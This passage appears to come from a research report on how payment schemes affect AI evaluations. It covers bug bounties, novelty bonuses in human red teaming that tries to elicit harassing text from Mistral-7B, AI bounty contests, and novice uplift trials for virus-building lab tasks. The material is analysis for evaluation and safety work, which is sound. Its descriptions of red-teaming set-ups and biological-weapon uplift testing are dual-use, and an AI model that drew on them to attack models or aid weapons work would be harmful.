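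The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but more of them were very productive. Wang and colleagues compared newcomers' bug counts over their first six months and found that a small group, rather than one exceptional person, accounted for the improvement. None of the most productive newcomers had moved from another Google programme. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers or worked harder for the higher reward. Some may also have come from other companies' programmes, in which case those companies lost some of what Google gained. Google's records can't fully separate skill from effort, but the veterans' results suggest that the higher reward did more than attract skilled newcomers.

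Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by distinguishing professionals, who earn much of their income from finding bugs, from people who come across a bug while using Google's products for something else. Professionals have good reason to respond to a higher reward, but people who find a bug by accident only need enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, and tripling the reward won't help them find more. Since most participants belong to the second group, a large reward could greatly improve the best results while leaving the typical participant's unchanged. An evaluator who raised pay for ordinary crowdworkers and found no improvement would have learned little about how professionals respond to higher pay.

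### What else might have changed at Google

Google raised its rewards for everyone at once, so nobody can observe how many bugs the same people would have found that autumn at the old reward levels. The two programmes with fixed rewards provide a partial comparison. Their combined total rose only from 14.9 to 16.5 bugs a month, and none of the changes by type of bug was statistically significant. But they cover different software and attract mostly different people, so something other than the higher rewards could have affected the main programme alone.

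One possible explanation for the increase is the separate programme that Google created in October 2024 for Cloud, its business computing service. Cloud had supplied about 40% of the main programme's bugs, and publicity about the new programme may have encouraged more people to examine Cloud. When Wang and colleagues excluded all Cloud bugs, the total no longer increased. Important bugs and exceptional reports still did, so the evidence for an effect on valuable bugs is considerably stronger than the evidence for an effect on the total.

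Removing the Cloud bugs may also hide a real effect. In December 2024 Google gave a large grant to some of the top bug hunters in its main programme, which diverted their attention from ordinary bounties. The researchers excluded bugs found through grants or special events, so these experts' work that month does not appear in the figures.

The number of flaws can also change. Google's engineers constantly add new code, which can add flaws, while each reported bug leaves one fewer to find. Reports of bugs in the most important systems tapered off later in 2025, as did exceptional reports, perhaps because the people attracted by the higher rewards had already found the bugs that were easier to find. But by then AI tools had spread among bug hunters and other companies had raised their own rewards, so the cause is hard to determine. An AI company that raised its bounty might also see a burst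 of discoveries followed by a decline, which could mean either that the model had become safer or that people had lost interest.

Despite these problems, the study has an advantage over most laboratory experiments on pay because the sums were large, the participants included professionals and they had months to respond. Its weakness is that it studied software bugs rather than AI failures. Breaking into a company's servers can require specialised knowledge that few people have, whereas anyone can type a message to a chatbot. Skill may therefore matter less for some AI red teaming, and a reward might bring in useful work from a wider range of people.

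### A bonus for finding something new

Red teamers who work separately often find the same flaw. A bonus for harmful output can make this worse, because it gives each person a reason to repeat whatever works. Dominik Rehse, Sebastian Valet and Johannes Walter tried to solve this problem by also rewarding novelty. They ran two experiments on Prolific, with 521 Americans in April 2025 and 554 in July. Walter reports both in the same dissertation as the immigration experiment.

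Participants had three chats with a model and tried to make it produce harassing text. Software immediately scored each reply from 0 to 1 for harassment. It also scored each reply from 0 to 1 for novelty, based on how much its meaning differed from that of replies other participants in the same group had already obtained.

Everyone received a fixed payment and could earn a bonus in each chat. In the control group, the bonus depended only on the most harassing reply. In the novelty group, it depended on harassment multiplied by novelty, so a very harassing but familiar reply earned little. Only the novelty group saw the novelty scores.

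In the first experiment, the bonus was multiplied by a novelty score between 0 and 1, so the novelty group could never earn more than the control group for the same reply. If the novelty group did worse, the reason could be lower pay rather than the new goal. The researchers therefore changed the scale to run from 1 to 2 in the second experiment, so that the novelty group could never earn less than the control group for the same reply.

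For example, suppose a reply scores 0.5 for harassment and 0.4 for novelty, and the maximum basic bonus is £1. A participant in the control group would earn 50p for it in either experiment. A participant in the novelty group would earn 20p (0.5 × 0.4) in the first experiment and 70p (0.5 × 1.4) in the second, where the novelty score is raised to 1.4.

The novelty group scored lower on the combined measure, harassment multiplied by novelty, in both experiments, although the researchers had expected it to score higher. The table gives the average scores for the reply in each chat that did best on the combined measure. The last column is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the bonus scheme had no effect.

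| Experiment and measure | Paid for harassment | Paid for harassment × novelty | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: harassment × novelty | 0.092 | 0.072 | 5.0% |
| First: harassment | 0.222 | 0.160 | 0.5% |
| First: novelty | 0.370 | 0.374 | 62% |
| Second: harassment × novelty | 0.097 | 0.079 | 7.4% |
| Second: harassment | 0.241 | 0.187 | 1.6% |
| Second: novelty | 0.354 | 0.358 | 65% |

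The combined score was about a fifth lower with the novelty bonus. Walter describes both differences as significant, but by the usual 5% standard the first is borderline and the second is not significant. The researchers had predicted an improvement, so testing only for a decline is too lenient. The fall in harassment is clearer in both experiments, and novelty hardly changed.

The bonus led participants in the novelty group to send the model a wider range of messages, but the model's replies were no more varied on average. When the researchers counted only replies above a minimum level of harassment, the replies to the novelty group were more novel at most of the levels they tried. Paying for novelty only when a reply passes such a threshold might work better, but the experiments didn't test this.

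Having two goals may have made the task too difficult, because participants had to find something that worked while avoiding what had worked for others. The result resembles the candle puzzle, in which prizes slowed people down when the solution was hard to see. It also shows that the effect of a reward depends on what it is for as well as its size. An organiser who pays for the wrong combination of qualities can get less of one without getting more of the other.

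### Skill mattered more than the bonus scheme

In both groups, the top half of participants produced nearly all of the combined value. Sorting people by their results guarantees some gap between the halves, and luck adds to it, but chance alone is unlikely to leave the bottom half with almost nothing. The novelty bonus did not improve either half's results. Participants kept using obvious approaches that rarely worked and neglected others that worked better.

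The researchers conclude that organisers should choose skilled people and train them before refining the bonus. This agrees with Camerer and Hogarth's view that effort achieves little without the knowledge a task requires. The experiments show that many participants lacked effective methods, but they did not test training, so they do not show how much it would have helped.

Participants also had an unusually easy target, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a small model with weak safeguards. The researchers chose it because almost everyone might have failed against a stronger model. Even so, the average harassment score was only about 0.2. Untrained participants would probably find even less with a well-defended model, and extra pay might make no visible difference to their results. It might make more difference for experts, because they would have more ideas to try.

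A rough comparison of the two experiments suggests that low pay did not cause most of the novelty group's shortfall in harassment. In the first experiment, the average scores imply that the novelty group earned at most about a third of the control group's bonus. In the second, the groups earned similar amounts, and the novelty group's bonus was more than three times as large as in the first. Yet its shortfall fell only from 0.062 to 0.054, much less than it should have if low pay had been the main cause.

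This comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of larger rewards, partly because the two experiments took place three months apart with different people. The change of scale also weakened the incentive to pursue novelty. In the first experiment, raising novelty from 0.2 to 0.4 doubled the bonus. In the second, the same improvement raised the multiplier from 1.2 to 1.4, which increased the bonus by only 17%. Either the larger rewards or the weaker incentive could have affected the novelty group's results.

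Neither experiment included people on a flat fee or randomly varied the size of the control group's bonus. The design makes it unlikely that lower pay explains why the novelty scheme did badly, but it can't show whether people would have found less with no bonus or more with one ten times as large.

In *Testing Novelty Incentives in Human Red Teaming*, an unfinished draft about the same experiments, Rehse, Valet and Walter (2025) report that the first novelty scheme produced more combined value per euro of bonus because its bonuses were so much smaller. The second scheme did not. A company choosing between the schemes would have to decide whether it wanted the most findings or the cheapest ones. For a severe risk, the harm from missing a flaw would usually far outweigh the savings on bonuses.

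### AI bounties and prize contests

Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have all launched bounty programmes in recent years for finding problems with AI systems. Other organisers run contests in which people attack a model or an AI agent until a deadline and the most successful share a prize. One contest that Feffer and colleagues include, run by Zou and colleagues in 2025, offered prize money and attracted at least 1,000 red teamers. Its instructions described five categories of bad behaviour and were written for people who already knew how to break AI agents, a very different group from crowdworkers trying it for the first time.

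Bounties and contests motivate people differently. A bounty pays for each valid discovery, so a second flaw earns as much as the first. A contest that pays only the leaders gives people further down little to gain from one more success, which was also the weakness of the prizes in the quiz experiment. Contests can still motivate people who enjoy competing or want a reputation in the field, and the creativity experiment suggests that competition can increase output.

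Large rewards can also attract worthless submissions. Wang and colleagues note that in 2025 people used AI tools to send bounty programmes so many poor reports that they sometimes overwhelmed the reviewers. An organiser who doubles the reward may also need more reviewers, or a real discovery could wait behind hundreds of invented ones.

Valid findings can rise for reasons other than a larger reward. In 2025 Google added AI products to one of the two programmes whose rewards it had not raised in 2024. Exceptional reports then increased in those two programmes, and most of the additional ones concerned AI products, which had given people new flaws to find.

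The effect of a reward on a contest's outcome is easier to see with a little arithmetic. Suppose that *n* people attack a model independently and that each has a probability *p* of finding a serious flaw. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 100 entrants each have an independent 1% chance of finding a flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%. A larger prize would raise this to 87% if it either doubled each entrant's chance or attracted another 100 entrants of the same ability. Attracting a single expert with a 50% chance instead would raise it to 82%. If entrants find a flaw after a contest raises its prize, any of these changes could have helped.

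Entrants tend to try similar things, so another hundred beginners would add less than the formula predicts. A few people with unusual skills would add more, which is another reason to care about whom a reward attracts.

By the same formula, if 100 people each had a 3% chance of success, they would all fail about 5% of the time. A contest that 100 people enter and nobody wins therefore doesn't rule out a 3% chance per person, and at that rate a thousand equally capable attackers would almost certainly find a way in. Later attackers may also have more to gain. Wang and colleagues report that brokers who buy software flaws offer far more than bounty programmes do, although they want only certain kinds. A contest with a modest prize therefore tests a model against people who considered that prize worth the effort.

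### Offering money to a model

An attacking model can't spend a bonus, but promising one might still affect its work because it learned from human writing, in which people often work harder for money. *Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether promising a model payment improves its work.

In one study, 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting the zeros in a table. One version of the prompt promised $0.50 for each correct answer, and another stated that there would be no payment. The models got 68.6% right with the promise and 68.1% without it. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, the models got 68.6% right with or without the promise.

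Each model tried each task 20 times, giving 3,680 answers for each version of the prompt, enough that an improvement of more than two or three percentage points would probably have been visible. Some models did better on particular tasks when promised money and others did worse, with no consistent pattern.

Belotti and colleagues found that one kind of promise made no detectable difference on short puzzles. Their conclusion that a model always makes its maximum effort, as its design defines it, goes further than this evidence. They limited each answer, including any reasoning, to 2,048 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so a model had little room to work for longer. None of the tasks involved attacking another system or trying again after a failure. An evaluator could easily repeat the experiment with an attacking model.

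Money can still improve automated red teaming when the organiser spends it on computing power, a better attacker or more attempts. Some of the methods in Feffer and colleagues' review stop after a fixed number of attempts, and one allows only 20 messages to the target. When the researchers replaced their small attacking model with a leading commercial one, attacks succeeded more often. An automated test with a small budget can therefore miss flaws for much the same reason as a test by badly paid people.

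Cheap AI also complicates tests with human attackers. Belotti and colleagues calculated that someone earning $0.25 for each correct answer could have made a profit by giving the tasks to any of the 23 models. A red teamer offered a large bonus has a similar reason to ask a model for help. A real attacker may do the same, so an organiser who wants a realistic test might allow it. But if higher pay leads more people to use AI, better results no longer show how much harder they tried.

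## Motivation in trials of AI help with dangerous tasks

Someone determined to make a biological weapon might keep trying for months despite repeated failures. Most participants in uplift trials are students or employees who agreed to try an unfamiliar task for a few hours or weeks, and they lose little if they fail. If they give up when an attacker would keep going, a trial may misjudge how much AI would help that attacker. But participants can also fail because they don't know how to use the models well, or because the task is too hard for almost any beginner.

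### What the largest laboratory trial paid for

In the summer of 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the research nonprofit Active Site ran the largest uplift trial to take place in a physical laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes the trial, in which 153 novices worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half had only the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The tasks used low-risk materials to imitate the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions for reaching the goals.

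The success rates below come from Active Site's own summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* None of the differences between the two groups is statistically significant.

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core task) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core task) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core task) | 18% | 12% |
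| Measuring genetic material (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Participants earned an hourly wage and "a bonus upon completion of the protocol". The paper doesn't specify the size of the bonus or whether completion meant staying to the end or succeeding at the tasks.

A recruitment advertisement from May 2025 suggests that the completion bonus was for staying to the end. Mercor's *Chemistry Specialist* uses Active Site's former name, Panoplia, and matches the trial's location, daily hours and end date. It offered $333.33 a week plus a $1,000 "completion bonus", for a stated total of $5,000. Including the bonus in the total would be odd if most people were likely to miss it. The organisation used different wording when it wanted to reward success. Panoplia Laboratories' *Molecular Biology Technician*, an advertisement for a six-week laboratory job in early 2026,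 offered $1,000 "contingent on successful completion of the tasks". This evidence is indirect, and the trial's final terms may have been different, since the 2025 advertisement was for 12 weeks instead of eight.

In the earlier effort formula, a bonus for staying to the end would count as part of the fee *w*, not as the bonus *b*.

The $1,000 would have been a weak incentive even if it had rewarded success at all three core tasks. About 6% of participants succeeded at all three, and a 6% chance of $1,000 is worth about $60, or less than 40 cents for each of the 156 hours. Participants may have expected better odds. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of people with AI would succeed, but even that chance would have been worth only $1.73 an hour.

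A much larger reward for success would have added little to the cost of the trial, because few people would have earned it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs one of the trial's senior authors, puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million. Paying $10,000 to each of the nine people who completed the core tasks would have added less than 5%, though it would have added more if the prize had helped more people succeed.

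Active Site has since changed its pay. It advertised a similar eight-week study in summer 2026 at $26.25 an hour plus a bonus of $230 to $2,400 (*Research Protocol Technician*), and offered the same terms for another round that began in September. The range suggests that the bonus depends on something participants do, but the advertisements don't explain what. For a separate laboratory job that autumn, it offered a $2,000 "performance bonus" (*Molecular Biology Associate*).

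Changes like these make it harder to compare trials over time. METR recommends running such trials about every six months, with the 2025 results as a baseline for what novices can do. If a later trial uses newer models and a new bonus and finds more uplift, either change could be the cause, because stakes can affect uplift as well as overall success.

### Signs that participants were trying

Participants attended an average of 37 of the 39 sessions, a high rate for a summer job. But a completion bonus would encourage attendance, so the rate is weak evidence of how hard they tried during the sessions.

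The number of attempts is a better sign of persistence. People without AI typically needed eight attempts to pass the warm-up task and four to succeed at cell culture. People with AI needed five and three. Repeating a tedious measuring exercise eight times shows persistence, but participants had little choice at first, because they couldn't start the other tasks until they had reached a minimum standard in the warm-up or ten days had passed.

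Participants also filled in a standard workload questionnaire each day. Average effort ratings were 5.7 in both groups in the first week and fell slightly by the eighth week, to 5.4 without AI and 5.1 with it. The similar ratings make it less likely that one group lost interest much faster than the other. However, people rated only the tasks they had worked on that day, so the averages leave out tasks they had abandoned. The ratings also measure how demanding people found the work, so they can't show how much harder people would have worked for a large prize.

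The records of AI use are more mixed. People with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but some used the models heavily and others hardly at all. About 40% never uploaded an image, although the introductory training had covered image tools and a photograph might have helped a model spot a problem. METR cites this figure as an example of how slowly people may learn to use AI well.

The 40% figure is probably too high because it leaves out images sent to Claude, which the researchers couldn't export. Claude models generated about a quarter of all the model-written text. It is also unclear whether the missing images mattered, since people who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture.

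People who used the models more weren't clearly more successful. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 39% higher odds of success at cell culture, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 29% lower odds to 173% higher. The trial therefore provides little evidence on whether more diligent use would have helped. Heavy use is also an imperfect measure of motivation, because people may ask a model more questions when their experiments are going badly.

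### Low motivation, low skill or a hard task

People who stayed to the end did only slightly better than the trial as a whole. Of the 128 people who met the trial's attendance standard, nine (7%) completed all three core tasks. If poor motivation were the main reason for the low success rate, this group should have done much better.

About 71% of the 128 participants succeeded at cell culture, which takes weeks of regular care, but only 20% of them succeeded at molecular cloning. Boredom is unlikely to explain a gap that large, since people had to be fairly conscientious to succeed at cell culture. They may have become discouraged by cloning because it was hard, but then the difficulty would still be the original cause of the low success rate.

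Part of the difficulty was that the models often gave people wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the cloning task. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than people without it, but they were no quicker to request the correct ones. People might have checked the advice more carefully for a larger reward, but a beginner who doesn't know what a correct answer looks like can check for a long time without finding the error. Similarly, the students in Nairobi thought for longer about base rates without solving the problem.

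Ability also mattered. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a reasoning test had nearly double the odds of success at cell culture. Participants took this test at the end of the trial, and nothing in the trial depended on the result. The American school pupils showed that effort can raise scores on such a test, so this one may have measured some motivation as well as ability.

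A few people did well at almost everything. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at virus production, about four people would have managed both, but at least nine did. They may have been unusually able, determined or both. These people are especially relevant to an evaluator worried about attackers, but there are too few of them to show whether AI helped.

Active Site attributes the low success rates to the difficulty of the tasks, the short time available and the participants' inexperience. The evidence mostly supports this explanation but doesn't rule out a smaller effect of motivation.

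Low success rates also make uplift hard to detect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of people to complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. More time, more training or a stronger incentive could have made the trial more informative by raising success in both groups, even if AI's effect on the odds had stayed the same.

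### A large uplift without a performance bonus

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, found much more uplift in work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 57 novices answered difficult biology questions or completed coding tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it, or about 3.4 times as high. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio.

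Ten of the novices, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology, did the written questions. Most of these ten were staff on an hourly wage "without performance incentives". The other 47 novices had scientific or technical backgrounds and did the coding tasks. The paper doesn't report what they earned, although it thanks "engineering volunteers". So people can show a large uplift without a bonus for doing well, at least on the written questions, though a bonus might have changed the size of the uplift.

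The researchers see an advantage in paying an hourly wage instead of a bonus for correct answers, because it gave people who were supposed to work without AI little reason to secretly use a chatbot on another device. In the Active Site trial, four of the 76 people without AI admitted using it at least once, even though the organisers had blocked it on the study's devices. This kind of cheating makes uplift look smaller, so a trial that pays for success needs stricter monitoring.

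The models often did better alone than with a novice. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with AI scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, the scores were 61% and 42%. A participant who copied every answer from the best model would have beaten the typical participant with far less work, but participants had no way of knowing which model was best.

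Laziness is a poor explanation for the novices' low scores, because about 83% of those with AI tried to check the models' answers. People who deferred to the models more tended to do better, so a bonus for accuracy could have lowered scores if it had made the novices trust their own judgment more, as a bonus did in an earlier experiment where participants predicted which students had won honours.

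Novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, by 28% to 21%. But a few participants had found some of the questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped using the test early.

Different time limits also weaken the comparison with experts. Novices with AI scored 28% on a virology test, and experts without it scored 22%, but the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half. Running out of time can lower a score as much as not trying, so the experts might have done better with as much time as the novices.

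### Short trials for AI developers

AI developers also run uplift trials to decide what safeguards a new model needs. According to the Scale AI and SecureBio researchers, Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter protections. The researchers also criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. In a trial with two groups of five, one person giving up lowers their group's success rate by 20 percentage points.

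Some of these trials are too short for persistence to matter much. Mercor's *STEM Uplift Trials ($40/h)* offered $40 an hour for a 16-hour study over two days with an unnamed "leading AI research lab". Participants had to write detailed protocols. To qualify, they had to have a science or engineering degree in a subject other than biology, have no laboratory experience, and be citizens of one of five English-speaking countries. A participant would earn $640, which is good pay for two days, but that is too little time to tell whether someone would persist for two months.

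Developers can also recruit participants with different levels of skill. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) tested biology experts and students, and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild uplift, too small to be conclusive. A moderately motivated expert may resemble some attackers more closely than a highly paid beginner does.

### Whether pay can imitate an attacker's motives

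*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether to pay participants so that they behave more like attackers. The paper describes a pilot study with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. The task was a common genetic engineering procedure that used harmless materials and took about three days.

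On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with ChatGPT and three without it had finished. A final test confirmed that three people with ChatGPT and two without it had made the intended product. The researchers don't claim that these small differences are statistically significant.

They suggest that pay could imitate a malicious actor's motivation, but they worry that it could also attract people who care mainly about the money and therefore approach the experiment differently. Such a person might, for example, look for the quickest way to satisfy the assessors, while an attacker needs something that works. Google's larger bounties attracted some unusually productive newcomers, so a change in who signs up can also be useful, but it makes the results harder to interpret.

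For ethical reasons, Romero-Severson and colleagues also advise against paying people so much that they feel unable to refuse or feel indebted to the researchers. They expect most trials to recruit college students, who they assume are already highly motivated. If so, a bonus would add little effort. But the American pupils who tried harder once they had money at stake are a reason to test that assumption.

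Even a very large bonus might be a poor imitation of an attacker's motivation, because an attacker may not want money. Someone acting out of ideology or revenge might accept injury or prison, and no ethics board would let a trial impose those risks.

The pilot study also did little to test persistence. When participants got stuck, an expert helped them continue so that the researchers could observe as much of the task as possible. This was a sensible way to find out where beginners have trouble, but it meant that no participant had to decide alone whether to keep going.

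### How persistence changes uplift

Romero-Severson and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that the number of people with AI in a trial should be roughly one divided by the chance that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the trial needs at least 100 people with AI.

An attacker with a 1% chance of quitting after each failure would make 100 attempts on average if all of them failed. The rule therefore uses 100 people to represent one very stubborn person. This works only if repeated attempts by one person resemble single attempts by different people. An attacker who learns from mistakes will do better than 100 people who each try once, and one who is missing a crucial piece of knowledge may fail 100 times in the same way.

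A simple model shows why persistence matters for uplift. Let *s* be the chance of success on each attempt and *g* the chance of giving up after each failure. A person either succeeds at once, or fails, carries on and is back where she started. Her chance of eventually succeeding, *P*, therefore satisfies

*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *g*) × *P*

which gives

*P* = *s* / (1 − (1 − *s*) × (1 − *g*))

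Suppose that AI doubles the chance of success on each attempt from 5% to 10%.

| Chance of giving up after a failure | Eventual success without AI | Eventual success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% | 18.2% | 8.7 points |
| 10% | 34.5% | 52.6% | 18.1 points |
| 1% | 84.0% | 91.7% | 7.7 points |

Moderately persistent people gain the most from AI help. Someone who is easily discouraged often quits before AI can make much difference, and someone very determined will probably succeed without it. AI mainly saves the determined person time, by cutting the average number of attempts needed to succeed from 20 to 10. A trial with half-hearted volunteers could therefore underestimate the uplift for real attackers or slightly overestimate it, depending on how persistent those attackers are.

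The result changes if a novice has no chance without AI. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on each attempt from zero to 1%. People with a 50% chance of quitting after each failure would eventually succeed about 2% of the time, so a trial with such people could easily miss the effect. People with a 1% chance of quitting would succeed about 50% of the time. Low motivation would therefore be most misleading in a trial of a task that novices cannot do without AI, have a small chance of doing with it, and can keep attempting.

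The Active Site trial wasn't in that position, because five people completed the core tasks without AI. However, the organisers gave them a laboratory and materials, and a real attacker might have neither.

### What money cannot supply

Active Site's participants had 156 hours of laboratory time. They were not allowed to study the subject between sessions, email an expert or post a question on a forum. A real attacker could read every evening for a year, pay for a course or recruit someone with experience. A bonus can make participants use their hours better, but it can't give them the extra time an attacker could have.

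The trial set fixed tasks, so participants who couldn't do the cloning could not complete the core sequence. Outside a trial, an attacker with the same problem could look for an easier method, choose a different weapon or wait for a better model. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, and participants had it for only about the last two weeks. METR points out that it may also take other people months to build tools that make a new model more useful.

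In other ways, the volunteers had an easier job than an attacker would. The organisers supplied the equipment and materials, divided the work into tasks and tested the submitted samples. Participants didn't have to hide purchases or worry about the police. The AI companies' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were also switched off, so participants didn't need the patience to get around them. That may matter less than it seems, because about 90% of the participants with AI in the Scale AI and SecureBio study gave no sign of trouble with safeguards.

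The volunteers may also have been more able than many attackers. Mercor advertised for people with a grade average above 3.5 out of 4, and 88% of the trial's participants came from science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Those who took the reasoning test averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population. An attacker could be less capable but far more determined, or could be a trained biologist who needs help with only one step. Paying the same students more would bring their determination closer to the first attacker's, but would not show how much AI could help the biologist.

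## How to set, test and report incentives in an evaluation

How much organisers should pay participants, and for what, depends on what the evaluation measures, although no bonus will turn a volunteer into a determined attacker.

### Deciding what to measure

Some evaluations measure a level, such as the share of people who follow a chatbot's bad investment advice. The stakes can directly change that level, so the organiser should either match the real stakes as closely as possible or limit the claim to the stakes used. For example, a result from participants who invested imaginary money should not be presented as the share who would follow the advice with real money.

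Other evaluations compare a model with people, who need a reason to do their best. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) measures a task's length by the time skilled people take to finish it. If those people dawdle, the task looks longer than it is, and a model that completes it looks more capable. METR therefore offered bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other participants. It kept 286 successful attempts out of about 460. But a speed bonus may lead people who fall behind to give up. Only successful attempts count towards the average, so the remaining times would then come from unusually quick people.

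In an uplift trial, which measures the effect of access to AI, both groups need the same pay rules, but their effort can still differ. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for such trials, warns that access may make people more motivated and engaged. Part of the measured uplift could then come from people working harder because they enjoy using the model. The guidelines recommend recording active and idle time, the number of AI queries and the number of revisions. These records can show whether one group gave up sooner, but not how people would behave with more at stake.

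### What to pay each participant for

Persuaders should earn a bonus for each success, because a prize for the top few does little to motivate those who expect to finish in the middle. But a persuader paid this way may ask the receiver to change their answer as a favour, or offer to share the money. To prevent this, the organiser can ban any mention of pay and check the transcripts. If the study is about honest persuasion, persuaders should also lose the bonus for making things up, since otherwise a successful lie earns as much as a good argument.

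Receivers should earn money for accurate answers when the question has one. Paying them to resist a misleading persuader would reward the behaviour that the study is trying to measure. In a trip-planning experiment, Kaur and colleagues paid participants £8 an hour plus 20 pence for each accurate answer. They considered paying more for correct answers when the AI was wrong, but decided against it because this would discourage blind trust, and they wanted to measure how much people rely on AI without such encouragement. Paying for accuracy has a milder version of the same drawback, because mistakes cost participants money, whereas many everyday users lose nothing by believing a false answer.

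If a question has no right answer, the organiser can still pay people to read carefully. For a study in which people judged the harm done by wrong decisions about hate speech, Kaur and colleagues suggest a bonus for correctly answering questions about the instructions, with no reward for any particular judgment. A political persuasion study could pay receivers for remembering what the chatbot argued, whether or not they agreed.

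Red teamers should earn the most for flaws that are both severe and distinct from those already reported. One untested option, suggested by the harassment experiments, is to pay extra for novelty only above a minimum severity. This could still distort the search, since people may split one flaw into several reports or concentrate on whichever category pays best. Paying only the first person to report a flaw gives people a reason to send in unfinished work. A small payment for promising leads would encourage them to report failures they can't yet explain.

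Participants in an uplift study should earn a bonus for each stage of the task that a test confirms they completed. A bonus for only the final result gives most people little to gain. For people without AI in Active Site's trial, a $500 bonus for completing all three core tasks would have been worth about $33 on average, while the same bonus for cell culture alone would have been worth $275. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing the procedure into segments that people can attempt even if they failed an earlier one, and judging success by measurements instead of an observer's opinion. These changes also make it easier to pay by stage. Harder stages should pay more, since people may otherwise spend most of their time on the easy ones.

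### Setting the amount

Eight of the 97 studies that Kaur and colleagues reviewed gave no information about incentives, and 47 offered both base pay and a bonus. Kaur and colleagues write that another 41 offered only base pay, but their other totals imply that 36 did and that five offered only a bonus. In 36 papers, researchers gave a purpose for the incentives, most often to make the experiment more realistic. Researchers discussed in only five papers how they had explained the scheme to participants. In one of the five, participants had to answer a question about the reward rules before they could start, which is a simple way to check whether they understood what they could earn.

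Kaur and colleagues propose a five-step method, the Incentive-Tuning Framework.

1. Decide what behaviour the payment should encourage.
2. Set a fair base rate, using the minimum wage, the platform's advice, similar studies and a pilot.
3. Design the bonus by choosing its size, its type, the measure of performance and the rule that converts performance into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether the bonus motivated them.
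5. Consider how the scheme may have affected the results.

The fourth step is the most directly useful for judging stakes. If most pilot participants say they ignored the bonus, the organiser can change it before the main study. But people may not know how they would have behaved without the bonus, so their answers can't replace a comparison group.

Kaur and colleagues illustrated the method by redesigning the incentives of two published studies, but they did not rerun either study, so there is no evidence yet that the method changes results. Their review also found mixed evidence on whether bonuses matter in this field. In one experiment, rewards affected how much people over-relied on AI, but in another, the amount at stake did not affect how much people trusted a model, at least within the limited range tested.

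### Three ways to find out whether pay matters

The most direct way to test how bonuses affect results is to recruit everyone on the same terms and then randomly assign them to different bonuses. Three levels are better than two if the budget allows, because a very small bonus can reduce effort and a very large one can make people perform worse under pressure. An organiser who compares only a flat fee with a large bonus might see no difference and miss an improvement from a moderate bonus.

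A second option is to run a lower-paying and a higher-paying version of the evaluation and check whether they lead to the same decision. This puts rough bounds on the effect of pay with fewer participants than a precise measurement would need. It works only over the range of pay tested, and only if the result doesn't peak between the two pay levels.

Random assignment is better here too, but organisers may have to recruit for the two versions separately. *Do participation rates vary with participation payments in laboratory experiments* found that small increases in the advertised payment are unlikely to change the participation rate much, which is mildly reassuring about selection effects. However, the two offers could attract different people even if the participation rate stayed the same.

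The third option is to pay a large sum to a few participants chosen at random. If they know this before they start, they form a small high-stakes group that the organiser can compare with everyone else. Suppose 50 of 500 participants can earn $200 for success and the rest receive only the flat fee. The bonuses cost at most $10,000, compared with $50,000 if half the participants could earn them. But the smaller group makes the comparison less precise, and the worked example below shows by how much.

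Organisers can also draw the winners at random afterwards, so that everyone works for a chance of being paid. A one-in-fifty chance of a $500 bonus costs the same on average as a guaranteed $10 bonus. *Shall we pay all* points out that paying fewer people without increasing the prize lowers the expected stake. Unlike a contest, a random draw doesn't require participants to beat one another. But if everyone is in the draw, organisers need a separate group on a flat fee to learn whether the draw had any effect.

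The evidence on such draws is mixed. Aydogan, Berger and Theroude (2024) found that paying only 10% of participants gave similar results to paying everyone when people made choices involving risk and ambiguity. In the £5 dictator game, however, people with a one-in-ten chance of payment behaved like those with no chance. Both experiments measured preferences, so neither shows whether a draw would make a persuader or a red teamer work harder. *Pay Few Subjects but Pay Them Well* (2016) compared large prizes for a few people with smaller prizes for more people. Random payment was already common in large experiments, but the paper describes its power to motivate as insufficiently explored.

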